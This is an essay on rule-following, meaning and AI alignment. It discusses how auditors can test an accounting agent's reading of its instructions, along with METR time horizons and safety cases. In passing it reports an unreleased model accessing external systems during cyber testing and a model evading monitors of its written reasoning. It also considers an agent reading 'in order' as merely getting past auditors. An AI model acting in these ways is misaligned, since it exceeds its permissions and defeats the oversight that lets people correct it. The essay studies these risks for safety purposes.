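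A language model's account of its method is also weak evidence because the model learned from people's explanations of theirs. Asked how it worked out 36 + 59, a model may reply that it added 6 and 9, wrote down 5 and carried the 1, as a person would. We would expect this reply whether the model had carried the 1, turned a set of dials or combined dozens of heuristics, so it is hardly evidence for any of these methods. Even when a model writes out its steps before answering, the answer may not come from those steps, and it usually didn't when Qwen3-32B added in columns.

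The auditor, however, wants a report on how the agent *reads the instruction*. The same test applies, namely whether the agent would have said something different if it had read the instruction differently.

An auditor can test whether an agent's answers about how it calculates totals are informative. She could train some copies of a model to include credit notes in their totals and others to leave them out, then ask each copy whether it includes them. Suppose 90 per cent of the copies that include credit notes answer yes. If 80 per cent of the others also answer yes, the copies are mostly repeating what a competent accountant would say. In that case, an auditor who starts out 50 per cent confident that an agent includes credit notes should be only 53 per cent confident after it says yes. If only 20 per cent of the others answer yes, she can be 82 per cent confident.

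This calibrates the reports against what the copies *do*, but not against what, if anything, they mean.

She should also check what the report is based on. An agent that has already left out three credit notes can look back at its work and conclude that it leaves them out. That may be true and useful, but a clerk could conclude the same from reading the work. She learns more by asking before the agent has produced anything, or by altering the component that handles credit notes and asking again. If the totals and the report both change, and the report does not depend on seeing the new totals, then the report probably draws on the same internal state that guides the work, which Davies would call a common cause.

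Asking the agent beforehand may change what it does. If it says that it will include credit notes, its answer becomes part of the text it works from, which may make it more likely to include them. The company would welcome that, but the auditor learns less about what the agent would have done if nobody had asked.

Specific questions are easier to check than general ones, and they can also reveal differences in meaning that general ones miss. Suppose the agent means quadd by "add" and uses all its other arithmetical words to match. If the auditor asks whether it means addition, it will say yes, and this will be true as it uses the words, because it also uses "addition" for quaddition. It would also agree that it always gives "the sum". To expose the difference, she has to ask about a case where the two functions differ, such as what total it would report for a single bill of $1.2 million.

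She cannot do the same for numbers so long that the agent could not take in the question. The agent might say, without being asked, that it means addition for all numbers, however long. When a bookkeeper says this, a primitivist can take it to express something the bookkeeper knows about herself. The agent would probably say it whether or not it knew this about itself, since people have written it so often.

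## Whether a difference in meaning that never shows in behaviour matters for safety

If the agent says it means addition for all numbers, however long, nobody can check that claim for the longest ones. The company's finance director might reasonably ask why anyone would want to, since no bill runs to four billion digits. The value in cents of everything the world produces in a year has about 17 digits.

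Her question suggests a dilemma for anyone who thinks that hidden facts about meaning make AI systems dangerous. It carries no philosopher's authority, so it has to stand on its own:

1. Either the difference between the intended reading of an instruction and a rival reading affects something the model will do, or it affects nothing the model will ever do.
2. If it affects something the model will do, it can leave evidence in the model's behaviour or in whatever produces that behaviour.
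3. If it affects nothing the model will ever do, then not knowing about it never leads to a harmful act.
4. Therefore, a difference in meaning either can leave evidence or leads to no harmful act.

The million-dollar rival can leave evidence, since a large enough bill exposes it and an engineer might find the component that checks for a million before any such bill arrives. Quus-N, which departs from addition only at a number N too long for the agent to take in, affects nothing the agent does. Nor does the difference between two copies of the agent with identical weights, if only one of them means addition. (If meaning facts explain nothing at all, every difference in meaning is like this.)

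The director can safely ignore a difference in meaning only if it would not show in *any* situation the agent could get into, including those that never arise. Suppose the agent takes "pay approved bills" to cover any bill with the word "approved" printed on it, and by luck no fraudster ever thinks of printing the word. This reading never leads to a harmful act, but the company could not have known that in advance. It fails the test because the auditor could expose it with one test bill. Quus-N passes, at least while the agent stays as it is.

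### Evidence that comes too late

The dilemma implies that a harmful difference can leave evidence, but not that the evidence will appear before the harm. If a fraudster prints "approved" on a bill, the first sign of the misreading may be the missing money.

In one such case in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during the company's internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The testing produced evidence only because the model had already accessed those systems. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

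Rare misreadings are the hardest to catch early. Suppose the agent's misreading affects one bill in 10,000, at random. The chance that a trial of 1,000 bills includes at least one of them is:

> 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

The company would need a trial of about 30,000 bills to raise that chance to 95 per cent. At 100 bills a day, that would take 300 days, and the company will probably want to use the agent sooner.

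The best reply is that a company can try to catch a misreading before it does much harm. It can let the agent pay only bills under $500 for the first year. It would receive 36,500 bills that year and should expect three or four bad payments, costing less than $2,000 in total. It can also hold each payment for a day so that a clerk can cancel it, or ask an engineer to look for the misreading before it affects any bill.

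This reply is much weaker when the first failure could be the worst, as it could be for a system that runs a chemical plant. It also assumes that monitoring works, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. But these problems don't depend on primitivism. Someone who thinks that meaning is a disposition faces them too, because a disposition can also stay hidden until it is too late.

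### A boundary that moves

Quus-N is harmless only because nobody can give the agent a number as long as N. Developers keep extending what models can handle, so a rival reading that can't affect behaviour this year might do so next year.

This hardly matters for invoices, since no bill needs more than 17 digits. It matters more for instructions whose difficult cases come late in a long piece of work. Suppose the company tells its agent to "keep the accounts in order until the auditors sign them off", and three weeks in, an honest correction would delay the sign-off. An agent that loses track of the job after an hour never gets that far, so it makes no difference yet whether it takes "in order" to mean accurate or just good enough to get past the auditors. A more capable agent would reach that point, and the two readings would then lead it to act differently.

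The best-known measure of how long a task AI models can manage comes from METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes or how long it can work unsupervised. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

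The latest of these figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

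We also can't infer the pace of change directly from the hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

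The result also depends on the kind of work and how the model does it. METR uses mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and says that they are "cleaner" than most paid work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how models do when they cannot write out their reasoning first. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. The rows below cover different models, so they show only how much the setting can matter:

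| Work | Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 12 hours |
| METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 4 hours |
| Questions answered without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 | 50% | About 3 minutes |
| Real work at OpenAI, with Naam's adjustments | 80% | About 16 minutes |
| Real work at Google | 80% | About 9 minutes |

The range of tasks AI systems can do is growing in real work too. OpenAI's agents completed 13 per cent of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35 per cent in the figures it published in November, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

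A time horizon is still only a loose guide to which readings are out of reach. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so adding more invoices does not make a task longer. A horizon is also less of a barrier than the length of N. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can attempt a task well beyond its horizon, but if it fails partway through, the auditor learns very little about how it would have understood the last part of the instruction.

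Models might also reach these late cases before they are good at deciding them, because deciding whether a late correction belongs in the accounts takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

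So developers cannot assume that a case now out of reach will stay that way. But a case becomes testable as soon as it becomes dangerous. If a new version of the agent can work for three weeks, the auditor can give it a three-week job with an awkward correction near the end, and she should do this before the company switches versions. The test takes time and money, and it again raises the worry that the evidence will come too late.

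Suppose that one of the two identical copies means addition and the other means quus-N, and that both get the same extra memory, so that they can read N. If physics determines what they do, they will still give the same total, and the difference in primitive meaning will be as harmless as before. In that case, an agent that starts giving wrong totals at N must differ physically from one that doesn't, so it is an ordinary engineering hazard. A primitivist could deny that physics determines what the copies do. Their totals might then differ, but the auditor could see that they did.

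### Trust, blame and obedience

A company may want more from its agent than safety. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record on METR's tasks won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. A manager might be uneasy about an agent that never pays bills but doesn't understand why it must not.

Much of the manager's unease is about what the agent will do next. A bookkeeper who understands a ban on payments will usually apply it sensibly to a kind of payment nobody mentioned. If understanding makes that sort of difference in behaviour, it can leave evidence that the manager can look for.

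But a difference in meaning may still affect whether an agent obeys a rule, and whether we can blame it for breaking one, even if it doesn't affect which bills get paid. A filing cabinet has never paid a bill without permission, yet it has not obeyed the ban. If only one of the two identical agents understands the ban, then only that agent obeys it. If both agents pay the same forbidden bill, we might say that the one that understands the ban broke a rule and the other malfunctioned.

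A defender of the dilemma can accept this and ask what the company should do about the two agents. It could reword the ban, retrain the agents or take away their access to the bank. Because the agents are identical, each remedy will work equally well on both, so the company has no safety reason to treat them differently. Blame might still be a reason to do so. Someone who thinks an agent deserves blame for breaking a rule only if it understood the rule will care which agent understood, but she will have no way to find out. Any workable liability rule would have to rely on facts a court could establish, such as who wrote the instruction and who gave the agent access to the account.

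This objection does show that the dilemma is only about harmful acts. A manager may also want to be understood, as people want from a colleague, and an agent that understands nothing does not give her that, even if its work is perfect.

### What the author meant

To verify that a model understands an instruction as intended, we have to compare what the model takes the instruction to mean with what its author meant by it. We have so far treated the author's meaning as a fixed standard, but it may be unsettled.

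When the manager wrote "add up the invoices", she may never have thought about credit notes. Suppose the auditor is 95 per cent sure that the agent counts them. The auditor is also 80 per cent sure that the manager meant to count them, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the manager meant nothing definite. If these are independent, the probability that the two meanings match is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. Perfect knowledge of the agent would raise it only to 80 per cent.

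Neither better tests of the agent nor better tools for reading its weights can close that gap. Primitivism does not necessarily close it either, because a primitivist can hold that the manager meant addition by "add up" as a basic fact and still accept that "invoices", as she used the word, left open whether credit notes count.

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, describe a chess tournament with one minute for each move, in which a player accidentally knocks over some pieces and stands them up again. The rules do not settle whether this counts against her minute. Officials can add a rule for such cases, but the new rule will have gaps too. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya argue that in a situation nobody foresaw, there may be no standard for calling one way of applying a rule a mistake. People who share a training and a culture still tend to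 apply rules in similar ways, and when they disagree, courts and committees can decide.

This is a gap in the dilemma, which assumes there is an intended reading for the model to miss. If there isn't one, the agent can cause harm without misunderstanding anything. If the manager's instruction doesn't tell it to include credit notes, for example, it might leave out $40,000 of them and overstate the company's costs. Such cases also affect measurements of what models can do. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards partly because some of the failures counted against the agents may have come from ambiguous tasks that researchers gave them.

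The best reply is that the company can settle the question by deciding now, for example, that credit notes count, whether or not the manager had that in mind. The agent can help by asking about unclear cases before it acts on them. The auditor can test whether it does, and will also want to check that it doesn't ask about every bill. Nobody needs to decide anything about quus-N, because even if the manager has never thought about numbers with four billion digits, none of her instructions will depend on them.

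### Reliable conduct without meaning facts

Many developers would say they need reliable conduct and can leave meaning facts to philosophers. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya reach a similar view through Wittgenstein. They define alignment as a match in *performance* and set aside whether the machine has the same picture in mind as its user. On this definition, a calculator that divides when asked for 3 + 3 is misaligned, and we can say so without knowing whether it thinks.

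They do not think that developers can achieve this match by writing longer instructions. If someone tells a machine to store as many oranges as possible, it may squeeze them. The developer can add an exception that forbids squeezing, or list everything else that matters, such as keeping the juice inside the skin. Neither list will ever be complete. They suggest three other methods:

- **Learning by watching.** The system sees people give and carry out commands in many situations, along with information about those people's psychology, social groups and culture.
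- **Feedback.** Trainers tell the system whether it carried out a command satisfactorily, but not why, because an explanation would be one more thing to misread.
- **Different software for different users.** Developers train several systems, each suited to people with particular habits and expectations.

The company could use the first method by showing the agent how clerks in several firms deal with credit notes. This seems sensible, because the agent would learn things that nobody had thought to write down. The advice to withhold explanations is less convincing for a language model. An agent that is told only "unsatisfactory" cannot tell whether it got the credit notes or the date wrong, so it may misread the verdict more badly than it would an explanation. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya leave experimental tests of their methods to later work. They also hold that machines, unlike people, cannot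 reassess a rule when something new comes up, but an agent that stops to ask a clerk about a strange credit note is already doing part of this.

Examples and feedback are finite, so more than one reading of an instruction will fit them. A developer who cares only about conduct still has to predict what the agent will do with the next bill, and "It doesn't count credit notes as invoices" is a concise way to state such a prediction. She can treat that sentence as a summary of the agent's dispositions, while a primitivist takes it to describe what the agent means, but both would run the same tests. Developers would therefore find it hard to work without hypotheses about how a model reads its instructions, though they don't need primitive meaning facts to form them.

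Engineers in other industries already have a standard for this kind of judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A short one for the accounting agent might run as follows:

> The claim is that the agent is safe enough to pay this company's bills up to $500. It handled test bills correctly for every currency and type of document the company receives. The company has decided that credit notes count, and the agent asks a clerk about documents it cannot classify. The bank refuses any payment above $500, whatever the agent requests, and a clerk can cancel any payment within a day. If the company raises the limit or changes the model, someone must make the case again.

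Critics can challenge any line of this argument, and the auditor has to answer them with evidence, but she does not have to prove that the agent means addition. "Acceptably safe" requires well-supported confidence, and "in a given context" excludes numbers that no bill will contain. The bank's limit protects the company whether the agent has misread its instruction, disregarded it or never meant anything by it. OpenAI's tighter controls in August 2026 work similarly, by restricting which systems and networks its models can reach and what permissions they have.
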